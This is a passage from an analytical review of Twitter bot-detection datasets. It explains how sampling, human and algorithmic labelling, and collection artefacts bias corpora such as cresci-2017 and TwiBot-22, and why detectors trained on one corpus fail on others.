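The humans in cresci-2015 went through stricter checks. In December 2012, the team opened an account called @TheFakeProject with the motto "Follow me only if you are NOT a fake" and publicised it among researchers and journalists. In twelve days it gained 574 followers. The team sent each one a link to a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, and 469 solved it. They were volunteers, mostly Italian, and many worked in research, journalism or social media. Solving a CAPTCHA shows that a person had access to the account that day, but not that the person wrote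 its posts.

The other humans in cresci-2015 came from 84,033 accounts that used the hashtag #elezioni2013 between 9 January and 28 February 2013, around Italy's general election. The team removed politicians, parties, journalists and bloggers, and sampled 1,488 of the roughly 40,000 accounts that remained. Two sociologists examined these over about two months. They discarded accounts that had no biography or no profile picture, and kept only those that both of them judged human, which left 1,481. With the 469 volunteers, this makes 1,950 humans. Hays and colleagues give a total of 1,957, which equals the volunteers plus the full sample, so the released file may include the seven accounts the sociologists rejected.

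A missing picture is a popular sign of a fake account, and one of the rule sets that Cresci and colleagues tested on the corpus awards points for a picture and for a biography. The humans from the election sample could hardly fail those two items, because the sociologists' rule had already removed accounts that lacked either. This part of the corpus can therefore show how many fake followers had pictures, but not how much rarer pictures were among them than among ordinary people.

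Cresci's team write that, for cresci-2017, they contacted random Twitter users with a simple question, checked the replies by hand and certified as human the 3,474 accounts that answered. Hays and colleagues noticed that a classifier could pick out these accounts by the word "earthquake". They found on Twitter that several of the accounts had posted the word, and that an automated account had then asked them for more information about their situation. Cresci's team confirmed that the data came from their earlier work on detecting natural disasters through social media.

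These humans had therefore all posted about an earthquake and answered a question about it from a stranger's account, which was run by a bot. They are very likely human, but they are poor evidence of how often people reply to others, because everyone who ignored the question is missing. To support Ng and Carley's finding that humans reply more than bots, a dataset would need humans who weren't selected for replying.

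Celebrity-2019 contains 5,970 accounts of famous people. There is little doubt about who these people are, but staff may write and schedule their posts, and few ordinary users have as many followers. Kai-Cheng Yang and colleagues combined this set with the pornographic bots for one of their analyses, because neither set contained both humans and bots. Almost any measure of popularity would separate the two groups, but this would help very little in telling an ordinary person from a bot.

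### What a search cannot show

Suppose that a tenth of all bots advertise jobs. If a team finds bots by searching for job advertisements, every bot in its corpus will advertise jobs, and the same would be true if the share were a hundredth or a half. The corpus therefore cannot show that bots in general favour job advertisements, or the hashtags that go with them, because the team used those advertisements to find the bots.

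The same problem appears in a weaker form when a search merely favours some accounts. If p is the share of all bots with a certain feature, and a search finds bots with the feature at rate a and bots without it at rate b, then

share of the corpus with the feature = ap / (ap + b(1 − p)).

When b is zero, as in the search for job advertisements, the share is 1 whatever p is. The share can also be too high for a feature that nobody searched for, such as posting links among accounts caught by decoys. If 10 per cent of bots post links and those bots are ten times as likely as others to follow strangers, 53 per cent of the bots in the corpus will post links. The corpus gives the true share only when a and b are equal, and researchers seldom know either number.

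Some measurements are therefore much less likely than others to be biased by how the accounts were found. For each search, the table lists what the search more or less guaranteed and a feature it did not directly select for. Features in the last column can still be biased if they tend to occur together with the guaranteed ones.

| Bots | Largely guaranteed by the search | Not directly selected |
|---|---|---|
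| Caverlee-2011 | Following strangers | Links per post |
| Yang-2013 | Malicious links | Number of followers |
| Bought followers | Following paying customers | Number of posts, completeness of profile |
| Rome reposters | Reposting one politician, similarity to one another | Number of followers |
| Talnts promoters | One hashtag, similarity to one another | Number of followers |
| Amazon advertisers | Product links, similarity to one another | Number of followers |
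| Botwiki-2019 | Open automation, recent activity | Links per post |

Selection can also affect a trend over time. An account in the Talnts group was included because it posted #TALNTS. The hashtag was probably absent from its early posts, before the campaign began, and must appear in some of the later ones. A monthly plot of the account's hashtag use is therefore likely to rise towards the date of collection, even if the owner had run similar campaigns for years with other accounts. Link use in the Amazon group could rise for the same reason. Alzahrani and colleagues found that links and hashtags were among the features that increased, and most of their accounts came from cresci-2017.

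Those accounts may really have posted more links and hashtags as a campaign got under way. But that rise can't show that bots in general were turning to links or hashtags, because the search was less likely to find accounts that had stopped using them before it began.

Researchers can remove some known artefacts. When Kai-Cheng Yang and colleagues added 1,987 accounts with Twitter's verification badge as examples of humans, they recorded all of them as unverified so that their detector could not learn to look for the badge. They also left out account age, which depends on the collection date, and found that including it made the detector less accurate. The links and hashtags in cresci-2017 are harder to correct for. Deleting every #TALNTS post would remove the obvious artefact, but it would also remove the behaviour that led the dataset's creators to the accounts.

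## Labels given by people and by algorithms

In other corpora, a person or a program examined each account before labelling it. Human labelling is more common. *Experimental Evaluation* (Kolomeets, Tushkanova and colleagues, 2024) sorted 41 papers by where their labels came from, and most used datasets that people had labelled.

People labelled the accounts in varol-2017, gilani-2017, rtbust-2019 and TwiBot-20 by looking at them. Researchers also decided the labels in stock-2018 and midterm-2018, but they found the bots through statistical patterns. Algorithms labelled almost all the accounts in TwiBot-22.

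### How the judges worked

Four volunteers judged the 3,000 accounts behind varol-2017. Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (*Online Human-Bot Interactions*, 2017) monitored a tenth of all public tweets for three months from October 2015. They found about 14 million English-language accounts that had posted at least 200 times in all and at least 90 times in those months. They scored every account with an early version of Botometer, then drew 300 at random from each tenth of the score range.

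The volunteers saw examples of bots and humans but got no precise instructions, because the team believed that no simple set of rules would work. They answered "human", "bot" or "undecided", and spent a little over half a minute on each account. Some accounts went to more than one volunteer, and pairs of volunteers agreed on these 75 per cent of the time. The team dropped the undecided accounts, which is presumably why the released corpus contains 2,573 accounts, 14 per cent fewer than the original 3,000.

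Gilani, Farahbakhsh and colleagues (2017), in *An in-depth characterisation of Bots and Humans on Twitter*, gave their judges a clearer task. They defined a bot as any account that "consistently involves automation" during the month of the study, April 2016. Four undergraduates reviewed every account and settled their differences by discussion. They could see which apps had sent an account's posts, which often reveals automation. All four agreed on 81 to 96 per cent of the accounts, depending on how popular they were. Unanimity among four people is much harder than agreement between two, so these students were far more consistent than Varol's volunteers. The definition and the list of apps probably both helped.

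Gilani's team sorted accounts into four bands, with roughly 1,000, roughly 100,000, roughly a million, and more than nine million followers. The lowest band held 94 per cent of the sorted accounts, but only 37 per cent of those the students labelled. Gilani-2017 therefore contains many well-known accounts, and its bots include the accounts of CNN and National Geographic.

The dataset rtbust-2019 comes from *RTBUST* (Mazza, Cresci and colleagues, 2019), which collected all reposts of Italian tweets from 17 to 30 June 2018. There were 9,989,819 reposts, by 1,446,250 users. Before labelling any accounts, the team removed those that averaged more than 50 reposts a day or fewer than two. The busiest accounts had turned out to be openly automated and harmless, and the team wanted bots that pass for people. The lower limit removed far more accounts than the upper one, and only 63,762 accounts, or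 4 per cent, passed both. The paper says that the average user reposted seven times a day, but its totals come to seven reposts per user over the whole fortnight, or one every two days.

The team then labelled about 1,000 of these by hand, following the advice in *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots* to compare accounts with one another. In describing the labelling, they don't report how many people did it, how often those people agreed or how disagreements were handled.

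Five paid crowdworkers judged each account in TwiBot-20. Feng and colleagues told them to look for unoriginal or irrelevant posts, heavy automation, links to phishing or advertising, repeated identical posts, and irrelevant links. A human spammer could show all of these signs except automation. The team mixed in control questions about obvious bots and humans, and kept only the answers of workers who got more than 80 per cent of these questions right.

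If Twitter had verified an account, the team labelled it human regardless of the workers' labels. For the others, it accepted any label that four of the five workers had chosen. It sent the remaining accounts a simple question by direct message and judged the replies. The researchers then examined the accounts that were still undecided and discarded those they could not agree on. The campaign produced 63,816 judgments. At five per account, these would cover about 12,760 accounts, some 900 more than the corpus contains. Judgments from rejected workers may explain part of the difference.

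### Agreement is not accuracy

Two judges may agree because both are right, or because the same misleading sign has fooled them both. Researchers usually report agreement as kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Varol's volunteers agreed moderately with one another, with a kappa of 0.41 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance). They agreed slightly more often with the detector (79 per cent) than with one another. Neither figure measures whether the labels were correct, although Varol and colleagues took them as grounds for high confidence in the labels.

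In gilani-2017 the student judges agreed with one another, but the detector BotOrNot, later renamed Botometer, matched their labels for only 43 to 59 per cent of accounts. Gilani and colleagues blamed the detector. It may well have been inaccurate, but the students were also using a different definition of a bot. They counted a news organisation that posts through software as a bot, whereas the detector's developers had trained it on the content polluters of caverlee-2011.

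Measuring the accuracy of labels requires accounts independently known to be bots or people. Cresci and colleagues asked crowdworkers to label 4,428 accounts from cresci-2017, which the researchers had already labelled. At least three workers judged each account, and the majority decided its label. The 247 workers came from 42 countries and all used Twitter. The exercise cost $410. Some accounts disappeared from Twitter during the exercise, leaving 4,286.

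| Accounts | Number | Majority was right | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional spambots | 1,516 | 91% | 0.007 |
| Social spambots | 1,393 | 24% | 0.186 |
| Humans | 1,377 | 92% | 0.410 |

The workers recognised crude spammers and people, but mistook three quarters of the social spambots for people. The team published separate figures for two groups of social spambots. The workers caught 51 per cent of the Amazon advertisers but only 8 per cent of the accounts that reposted the Rome candidate.

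Control questions could not have prevented this, because the bots in them were crude spammers from Chao Yang's collection. The team admitted only workers who got more than 70 per cent of the questions right, but a worker could easily do that without being able to recognise a single social spambot. TwiBot-20's control questions have the same weakness because they also used clear cases.

When every account in a group is of the same kind, a low kappa is little evidence of how well the judges did. The kappa for traditional spambots was low although accuracy was 91 per cent. Cresci's team concluded that the workers had rarely agreed about these accounts, but the low kappa doesn't show this. Suppose that each worker independently recognises a crude spammer 82 per cent of the time. Two workers will then agree on about 70 per cent of the spammers, and a majority of three will be right about 91 per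 cent of them. But because every account in the group is a bot, 70 per cent is also the agreement expected by chance, so kappa is zero.

These results depend on the labels that Cresci's team had given the social spambots by comparing them with one another. The workers looked at one account at a time, and an ordinary-looking profile gave them little evidence. The workers' ability may also matter. *The Rise of Social Bots* describes an earlier trial on Facebook and the Chinese network Renren in which people hardly ever mistook a real user for a bot, but the average worker did not do well alone.

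Kolomeets's team instead tested people's judgments against accounts supplied by bot traders. The team created fake groups on the Russian network VKontakte, bought likes for their posts from three traders who sold several grades of bot, and recorded which accounts delivered the likes. Sixty-two students who had attended lectures on bot detection then judged a mixture of these accounts and ordinary ones. After the team removed "I do not know" answers and the answers of two careless students, 2,434 judgments remained.

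| Grade of bought account | What the buyer gets | Share called a bot |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Software-made account with a sparse profile | 84% |
| Middle | Account with a filled-in profile, made by people or software | 79% |
| High | Real user's account, stolen or bought | 41% |
| Live | Presumably a person who performs tasks for money | 56% |

Kolomeets and colleagues conclude that people cannot recognise sophisticated bots and that researchers should stop using human labels for training. This conclusion depends heavily on their definition of a bot, which covers any account that someone can buy for malicious activity, including the accounts of people whom traders pay. A student who called one of the "live" accounts human was wrong by that definition, but would be right if a bot has to be automated. The experiment is good evidence that people recognise cheap fake accounts and often miss hired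 or stolen ones, but it is weaker evidence about whether they can recognise accounts run by well-made software.

The judges' accuracy also depended heavily on which human accounts were in the sample. They called only about 8 per cent of the ordinary accounts bots when those accounts belonged to university students. When the ordinary accounts were a random sample of VKontakte, the figure was 61 per cent, almost as high as the 66 per cent for bought accounts in the same test. Many accounts in a random sample are empty or abandoned, and some may really be bots. Still, a researcher who asked these judges to label a random sample would have got labels close to noise.

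### What the missed bots do to a corpus

Suppose a platform has 1,000 crude bots and 1,000 human-like ones, and a judge recognises 90 per cent of the crude bots and 25 per cent of the human-like ones. The judge will label 900 crude bots and 250 human-like ones as bots. Crude bots are half of all the bots but 78 per cent of those labelled as bots. The judge will label the other 850 bots, 750 of them human-like, as human, which makes the accounts in the human class look more like bots than real humans do.

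Adding more judges and dropping the disputed accounts makes the imbalance worse. Suppose five such judges work independently and the team keeps a label only if at least four agree.

| | Labelled bot | Labelled human | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 crude bots | 919 | 0 | 81 |
| 1,000 human-like bots | 16 | 633 | 352 |

After the disputed accounts are dropped, 98 per cent of the labelled bots are crude. (The second row adds up to 1,001 because the figures are rounded.) Most of the dropped accounts are human-like bots, which a researcher would need to study disguise. Real judges aren't independent, because they look at the same profile and notice the same things, so the true share would probably lie between 78 and 98 per cent. TwiBot-20 avoids some of this loss by following up disputed accounts instead of dropping them at once. Varol-2017 left out all its undecided accounts.

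If bots did become more human-like, judges who miss the human-like ones would understate the change. But a change of labelling method can also create an apparent trend. The same 2,000 bots, half of them human-like, could be labelled in two different years. A judge working account by account would produce a corpus in which 22 per cent of the bots are human-like. A later team that compares accounts with one another might catch 90 per cent of both kinds, and half of its labelled bots would be human-like. The share of human-like bots would more than double from one corpus to the next, although the bots were the same. Cresci and colleagues recommended this switch in 2017, for good reasons, and rtbust-2019 was labelled in line with their advice.

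### Labels from statistical patterns

The bots in stock-2018 are accounts that tweeted about companies' shares. According to *Scalable and Generalizable Social Bot Detection through Data Selection*, the researchers started with accounts that had used certain stock symbols during five months of 2017 and picked out those with similar timelines. The original study, *Cashtag piggybacking* (Cresci, Lillo and colleagues, 2018), describes coordinated groups that mentioned low-value shares alongside popular ones, probably to promote the low-value shares. A few months later, Twitter had suspended 37 per cent of the suspected bots.

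In Midterm-2018, Kai-Cheng Yang and colleagues identified the humans by hand and the bots by suspicious correlations in when the accounts were created and when they posted. Twitter later suspended most of those bots. The team says this confirms the labels, but a suspension doesn't show that software ran an account.

Stock-2018 can't show how many bots work alone, because accounts had to resemble one another to be labelled as bots. The social spambots in cresci-2017 have the same limitation.

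Labels made by such different methods can conflict. When Yang's team trained a classifier on one corpus and tested it on another, some combinations did worse than random guessing, and in those cases features that indicated bots in one corpus indicated humans in the other. The team suggests that annotators applied different standards, but adds that its classifier used only 20 profile features and that a richer set might remove some of the contradictions.

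### How TwiBot-22 combined rules and classifiers

TwiBot-22 has a million accounts, too many for people to read, so Feng and colleagues labelled them by weak supervision. This method combines many labels that are easy to produce but unreliable, in the hope that their errors cancel out.

The team first asked 17 researchers from its own group to judge whether 1,000 randomly chosen accounts were bots. Five researchers judged each account, and the majority answer became its label. The team set aside 200 of these accounts as a test and used the other 800 to train seven classifiers. Three of the classifiers used profile data such as account age and follower count. The other four were neural networks, three of which also used an account's connections to other accounts. The team also wrote eight rules by hand, based on features such as spam words and whether Twitter had verified the account.

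Each classifier gave every account a probability of being human, p₀, and of being a bot, p₁. The team measured its uncertainty as

φ = −(p₀ log p₀ + p₁ log p₁),

which is largest when the two probabilities are equal. They threw away the most uncertain 40 per cent of each classifier's predictions. They then fed the rules and the remaining predictions into Snorkel, a program that weighs such votes and returns a probability for each account. Finally, they trained another classifier on those probabilities, and its output became the published labels.

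The idea behind this kind of weighing is easiest to see in a simplified model. Let vⱼ be the vote of rule j: 1 for "bot", −1 for "human" and 0 if it abstains. Let aⱼ be the share of its votes that are right. If the rules make their errors independently, then

P(bot | votes) / P(human | votes) = [P(bot) / P(human)] × ∏ⱼ [aⱼ / (1 − aⱼ)]^vⱼ.

When a rule that is right 80 per cent of the time labels an account a bot, the odds that the account is a bot rise by a factor of four. If a second rule, right 60 per cent of the time, labels the same account human, those odds fall by a factor of 1.5. If bots and humans are equally common, the account then has a 73 per cent chance of being a bot.

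The clever part is estimating the accuracies without knowing the right answers. Let cᵢⱼ be the share of accounts on which rules i and j agree, minus the share on which they disagree. If their errors are independent and they are equally accurate on bots and humans, then cᵢⱼ = (2aᵢ − 1)(2aⱼ − 1). With three rules that never abstain,

(2a₁ − 1)² = c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃.

If the rules are better than guesswork and each pair agrees on 68 per cent of accounts, each c is 0.36 and each rule is right 80 per cent of the time.

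The formula gives wrong estimates when rules share their errors. Suppose that rule 2 is a copy of rule 1. They always agree, so c₁₂ is 1, and the formula estimates that both are always right when they are right only 80 per cent of the time. It also lowers the estimate for the independent third rule from 80 to 68 per cent. A more elaborate model can allow for such dependence, but only if someone specifies it or the program can detect it.

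TwiBot-22's seven classifiers were different, but they all learned from the same 800 accounts, and the four neural networks took the same description of each account as input. If the researchers had mistaken a certain kind of bot for humans, all seven classifiers could have learned the mistake, and their agreement would have made the wrong labels look reliable. Discarding uncertain predictions doesn't correct mistakes that the classifiers share. The final classifier also still had to label every account, including the difficult ones, after learning mainly from accounts that the earlier classifiers had labelled with high confidence.

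### What the check against experts can show

The published labels agreed with the researchers' judgments for 181 of the 200 test accounts (90.5 per cent), with a margin of error of about four percentage points.

The overall accuracy is also a poor measure of how well the method identifies bots. In the whole corpus, 14 per cent of accounts are labelled "bot". If the proportion was the same among the test accounts, 28 of them were bots, and a program that labelled every account human would have been 86 per cent accurate. If all 19 errors were missed bots, the method found only nine of the 28. If they were all humans labelled as bots, 40 per cent of the accounts it called bots were human. Readers would need separate error rates for bots and humans to distinguish these cases.

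TwiBot-20's "80% accuracy standard" was the pass mark for crowdworkers on the control questions. It did not measure the accuracy of the dataset's labels, which also went through several further checks. Feng's team nevertheless compares it with the 90.5 per cent for TwiBot-22 and concludes that the new labels are considerably better. *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* later states that TwiBot-22's labels were found to be 10.5 per cent more accurate than TwiBot-20's, which is 90.5 minus 80.

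In a second, fairer check, six researchers judged 500 random accounts from each corpus, with three researchers judging each account. They agreed more often with the labels in TwiBot-22, which is evidence that its labels are closer to specialists' judgments. But those judgments may be wrong, since the researchers also looked at accounts one by one. If they missed most of the human-like bots, as Cresci's crowdworkers did, a label that correctly identified such a bot would count as an error.

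### When old detectors help to make new labels

The 17 researchers who labelled accounts for TwiBot-22 had all run experiments on TwiBot-20, so the earlier corpus may have shaped their idea of a bot. Other corpora depend more directly on older detectors, whose output was used either to select the accounts that people judged or to help determine the labels.

Varol-2017 used a detector's scores to choose the accounts that volunteers labelled. The volunteers could disagree with the detector, and up to 30 per cent of their answers did, even among the accounts with the highest scores. But the scores still affected which bots got into the corpus. Suppose that 5 million accounts had scores in the lowest tenth of the range and 2 per cent of them were bots, while 100,000 accounts had scores in the highest tenth and 90 per cent of them were bots. The low group would then have 100,000 bots and the high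 group 90,000. A sample of 300 accounts from each would contain about six bots from the low group and 270 from the high group, so the new corpus would include very few of the bots that the old detector gave low scores.

A researcher can correct for this by weighting each account according to how many accounts had similar scores. Varol and colleagues did so when they estimated their detector's overall accuracy at 86 per cent. Anyone who downloads only the account identifiers and labels can't make this correction, because they don't have the scores.

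Varol's team also used these scores to compare older and newer bots. Bots from caverlee-2011 mostly scored around 0.9 and the newly labelled ones around 0.6, and the team described the newer bots as more sophisticated. That may be true, but some gap would have appeared even if bots had stayed the same. The team had trained the classifier on 10,000 accounts from caverlee-2011 and only 2,000 of the new ones. They had also drawn the new accounts evenly from the whole range of an earlier detector's scores, which guaranteed that some had middling scores from that detector.

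The detector later used their estimate that 9 to 15 per cent of active English-language accounts were bots. From May 2018 Botometer displayed a "complete automation probability", which depends on the assumed share of accounts that are bots. Kai-Cheng Yang and colleagues set that share at 15 per cent, citing the earlier estimate. If the old detector had overestimated the number of bots, the new one would have given accounts too high a probability of being automated.

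Feedback-2019 contains accounts that Botometer's users reported because they thought it had misclassified them. Kai-Cheng Yang, one of Botometer's developers, labelled 143 of the reported accounts as bots and 386 as humans. Because only one person labelled the accounts, agreement between labellers cannot be measured. The team then added the accounts to Botometer's training data.

This is a sensible way to correct a detector, but it gives an odd sample of bots, because an account entered the corpus only if somebody looked it up and disliked the result. In a survey of 731 visitors to Botometer's website, occasional users worried more about people being called bots than about bots being missed, and the developers mention users who check their own accounts. That may be why 73 per cent of the corpus is human. A bot that both Botometer and its users mistook for a human would have prompted no complaint.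 The corpus is predictably hard for detectors. The best of those that Feng's team ran on it for *TwiBot-22* got 77.4 per cent of the labels right, when calling every account human would have got about 73 per cent.

TwiBot-22 raises a different problem, because Feng's team labelled it with the help of some of the same kinds of classifier that they then tested on it. Of the 35 detectors they tested, the three most accurate on TwiBot-22 were BotRGCN, GAT and GCN. All three are neural networks that use an account's connections, and all have close counterparts among the seven classifiers that helped to label the corpus. GCN came third on TwiBot-22 but only thirteenth on TwiBot-20, where people had made most of the labelling decisions. Feng's team concludes that detectors which use connections generally work better. Results on TwiBot-20 support this, since other detectors of that type lead there,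 but TwiBot-22 can't independently confirm it, because a detector may do well on that dataset by reproducing the labelling method, including its errors.

The *TwiBot-20* and *TwiBot-22* papers also treated their test results as signs that bots had evolved. Botometer labelled 96 per cent of accounts correctly in cresci-2017 but only 56 per cent in TwiBot-20, and Feng and colleagues concluded that bots had changed to evade older methods. But Botometer's developers had added cresci-2017 to its training data in 2018, so it had probably seen many of those accounts before. Also, cresci-2017's labels came from campaigns and purchases, while TwiBot-20's came from crowdworkers. Detectors did 2.7 per cent worse on average on TwiBot-22 than on TwiBot-20, and the *TwiBot-22* paper again suggested that evolving bots might be responsible, although the method of labelling had changed from people to algorithms.

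Feng's team tested TwiBot-20's labels by checking whether its bots matched earlier descriptions. The bots had fewer followers relative to the accounts they followed, and slightly more random names, and the team took both findings as support for the labels. But the bots had also posted less than the humans, whereas earlier work had found that bots post more. The team explained this mismatch by saying that bots have evolved and now limit their posting to avoid detection, and it reported finding bots that post in bursts and then go quiet. Another possibility is that the human class contained many busy verified accounts, which the team had labelled human without further checks. Comparing the bots with only the unverified humans would help distinguish between the two explanations.

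## How much of the label is the collection method

A collection artefact is a feature that separates bots from humans in a corpus only because of the collection method. In cresci-2017, for example, the word "earthquake" identifies accounts as human only because the human accounts came from a project on natural disasters. Hays and colleagues searched eleven corpora for such artefacts by testing how well very simple rules could reproduce the labels.

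### One question can be enough

Their rules were shallow decision trees, which sort accounts with only a few yes/no questions, such as whether an account has more than 100 followers. A program chooses the questions that best split the labelled accounts. Shallow trees are easy to read, but published detectors often combine a hundred or more large trees or use neural networks, which makes it hard to work out why they labelled an account as they did.

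For each corpus, Hays and colleagues trained decision trees with depths of one to four and reported the shallowest tree that did nearly as well as the best. They limited the trees to the kinds of data that the best published detector for that corpus had used.

Accuracy can mislead when one class is much larger than the other, as in yang-2013 and TwiBot-22, so Hays and colleagues also report

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of bots labelled "bot" + share of humans labelled "human").

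A program that calls every account human has a balanced accuracy of 0.5, the same as a coin toss. The tree for yang-2013 had an accuracy of 0.96 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.79. These two figures imply that it classified almost all the humans correctly but only about 58 per cent of the bots.

The last column of the table comes from a separate test of a larger detector, which was trained on the other corpora but not on the one in that row.

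| Corpus | Questions per account | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy after training on the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cresci-2017 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| cresci-2015 | up to 3 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| midterm-2018 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| yang-2013 | up to 4 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| pan-2019 | up to 2 | 0.92 | 0.92 | not tested |
| caverlee-2011 | up to 2 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
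| TwiBot-20 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| stock-2018 | up to 3 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| feedback-2019 | up to 3 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| gilani-2017 | up to 3 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| rtbust-2019 | up to 4 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.53 |

On cresci-2017, at least two questions can each be used alone to tell bots from humans with an accuracy of 0.98. One is whether the account has posted the word "earthquake". The best published detector for this corpus, a neural network, is almost perfect, so its added complexity improves accuracy by only about two percentage points. A detector that relied on the earthquake question would label most people on Twitter as bots.

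Checking only whether Twitter had verified an account separates bots from humans in TwiBot-20 with an accuracy of 0.82, five points below the best published detector. Feng's team had labelled every verified account human, and Hays and colleagues point to two other ways the collection method may have strengthened the link between verification and the human label. The crawl started from well-known users and spread along follower links, and verified users probably often follow one another. Also, only unverified accounts could be dropped when annotators disagreed.

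The tree for caverlee-2011 uses the date an account was created. Very few of the polluters had joined Twitter more than a month before Lee's decoys began running in December 2009, probably because spam accounts don't last long. The people in the comparison group could have joined at any time. A fixed cut-off date would therefore work well in 2010, but by 2015 it would wrongly flag the many people who had joined in the meantime. A researcher who used it every year would see the measured share of bots rise.

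The trees did worst on rtbust-2019, where they were 22 points less accurate than the best published detector. That detector used the time between reposts, which Hays and colleagues didn't have. The gap was nine points on gilani-2017, which came from a general sample of the live stream rather than a search for bots.

A simple rule may succeed on a corpus because of how the corpus was collected, or because bots really are easy to recognise. If bots are easy to recognise, a rule learned from one corpus should also work on another.

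### Detectors that fail on the next corpus

To test this, Hays and colleagues trained a random forest, a detector made of many decision trees like Botometer's, on each corpus and tried it on the others. The forests used counts of an account's followers, the accounts it followed, its posts and the Twitter lists that included it, because nearly all the corpora recorded these. For most pairs of training and test corpora, the forest did no better than guessing, and using every feature the two corpora shared gave similar results. Some forests did clearly worse than guessing, as also happened in the similar test by Kai-Cheng Yang and colleagues.

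Each forest was trained on all the corpora but one. Balanced accuracy was 0.71 to 0.83 on accounts from the training corpora. On the corpus left out, it fell to 0.55 for TwiBot-20 and 0.52 for gilani-2017, but stayed high for cresci-2017 and cresci-2015, which overlap.

If bots had changed, detectors trained on old bots would also fail on new ones, which may explain some of the failures but can't explain most of them. Stock-2018, midterm-2018, rtbust-2019 and feedback-2019 all date from roughly 2017 to 2019, yet forests trained on three of these four scored only 0.53 to 0.56 on stock-2018, rtbust-2019 and feedback-2019. They did well on the much older fake followers in cresci-2015. Cresci recommended in 2020 that researchers test detectors both on other types of bot and on later periods. The effects of type and period are hard to separate with these corpora, because a later corpus usually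 also contains a different type of bot.

Other researchers knew about the problem before Hays and colleagues. In *LOBO*, Echeverría, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2018) ran a "leave one botnet out" test. A botnet is a group of accounts controlled by one operator. They gathered more than 1.5 million bots in about 20 classes, including 357,000 accounts that tweeted only quotations from Star Wars novels. They collected human accounts by starting from one real user and following chains of friends for up to four steps.

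Their best detector was almost 98 per cent accurate when trained on examples of every class. They then drew 500 accounts from each of the larger classes, removed one class from the training data and tested the detector on that class. They did this 100 times for each of 13 classes. On average, the detector recognised 57.5 per cent of the bots in a class left out of its training data.

The paper compares this 57.5 per cent with an accuracy of 94.3 per cent when no class was missing. The higher figure hardly varies from class to class, so it probably includes humans, whereas the lower one covers only bots. A fairer comparison comes from a follow-up experiment, in which the detector recognised 58 per cent of the missing class's bots on average with no examples of that class, and 92 per cent with 256 examples.

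Results varied widely around these averages. The detector recognised 98 per cent of one unseen spam botnet but under 3 per cent of three groups from cresci-2017. The lowest figure, 0.7 per cent, was for a group of 3,320 accounts. The paper's text describes them as the Rome reposters, but the group's size fits the promoters of the Talnts app. In the follow-up experiment, the detector recognised 72 per cent of this group when given eight examples and 95 per cent when given 32. A detector can therefore recognise nearly all of such a botnet from a few of its members. For the bots caught by decoys, however, 256 examples raised recognition only from 80 to 84 per cent.

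The average of 57.5 per cent is probably too high, because two of the classes draw on the bought followers that cresci-2015 and cresci-2017 share. When the detector was tested on one of these classes, its training data almost certainly included many of the same accounts from the other. Without these two classes, the average falls to 52 per cent.

Training on more datasets does not reliably make a detector better at classifying new accounts. Kai-Cheng Yang and colleagues trained detectors on all 247 usable combinations of eight datasets. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random bot higher than a random human, with 0.5 equal to chance. The combination they chose as best left out caverlee-2011, the pornographic bots and the purchased followers. On midterm-2018 it had an AUC of 0.99, compared with 0.83 for a detector trained on all eight datasets. On gilani-2017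 the gain was only from 0.64 to 0.68. The team chose this combination partly by its results on these supposedly unseen datasets, so its scores are somewhat inflated. Still, extra data shouldn't make a detector so much worse if all the datasets are correctly labelled samples of the same population.

Sayyadiharikandeh, Varol and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers*, blamed the variety of bots for detectors' poor performance on kinds they weren't trained on. The most useful feature for identifying fake followers was how many accounts they followed compared with how many followed them, while for traditional spambots it was their use of adjectives. The team trained a separate classifier for each type of bot and one general classifier, then used the result with the highest confidence. This method became the fourth version of Botometer.

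On average across six test datasets, the share of bots the method caught rose from 42 to 84 per cent, and the share of flagged accounts that were bots rose from 52 to 64 per cent. But the test datasets overlapped, and two contained bots that were also in the training data. When the team pooled the test data and removed duplicates, the share of bots caught rose only from 77 to 86 per cent. The team warned that the results depend heavily on the choice of datasets, and that it is easy to pick datasets that make any method look bad.

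### Telling which corpus a bot came from

Specialised classifiers work well on new bots only if the datasets for each type represent that type. For example, purchased followers in one dataset must resemble purchased followers elsewhere. Hays and colleagues tested this by grouping the bots by type, much as Botometer does, and training shallow decision trees to tell which dataset each bot came from. They did the same for the humans.

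| Accounts | Datasets | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spammers | 7 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Fake followers | 2 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Other bots | 3 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| Humans | 6 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.17 |

This is the most important of their experiments for claims about change. A decision tree with at most four questions could identify which dataset a spam bot came from with an accuracy of 0.97. Spam bots from different datasets therefore differ in obvious ways, and anyone who compares an older dataset with a newer one is also comparing two collection methods.

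The figure of 0.97 needs qualifying because about three quarters of the spammers are pornographic bots, and a program that always gave that answer would be right that often. The balanced accuracy of 0.75 is better evidence, because guessing would score only 0.14. Six of the seven datasets, all but the pornographic bots, are parts of cresci-2017, so the seven are not independent corpora.

Some of the clues also come from what the operators wanted rather than from how researchers searched. The Rome reposters tweeted in Italian because they were promoting an Italian candidate. Most of the pornographic bots had liked several posts, while other spammers had not. The experiment can't separate the effect of the search from that of the operator. Either can make a newer corpus differ from an older one even if bots in general stayed the same, so both cause the same problem for comparisons over time.

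Human accounts are a useful check because they are not redesigned to evade detectors. The tree still identified which dataset a human account came from far more often than guessing would. Some of this may reflect changes in Twitter between the collection dates, and some must reflect who was selected, since one dataset contains celebrities and another contains people who solved a CAPTCHA. Datasets can therefore differ clearly even if bots have not adapted.

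A single question separated the fake followers bought in 2013 from those in a later purchase, with a balanced accuracy of 0.94. This difference may only reflect a change of supplier.

### Results from 2026

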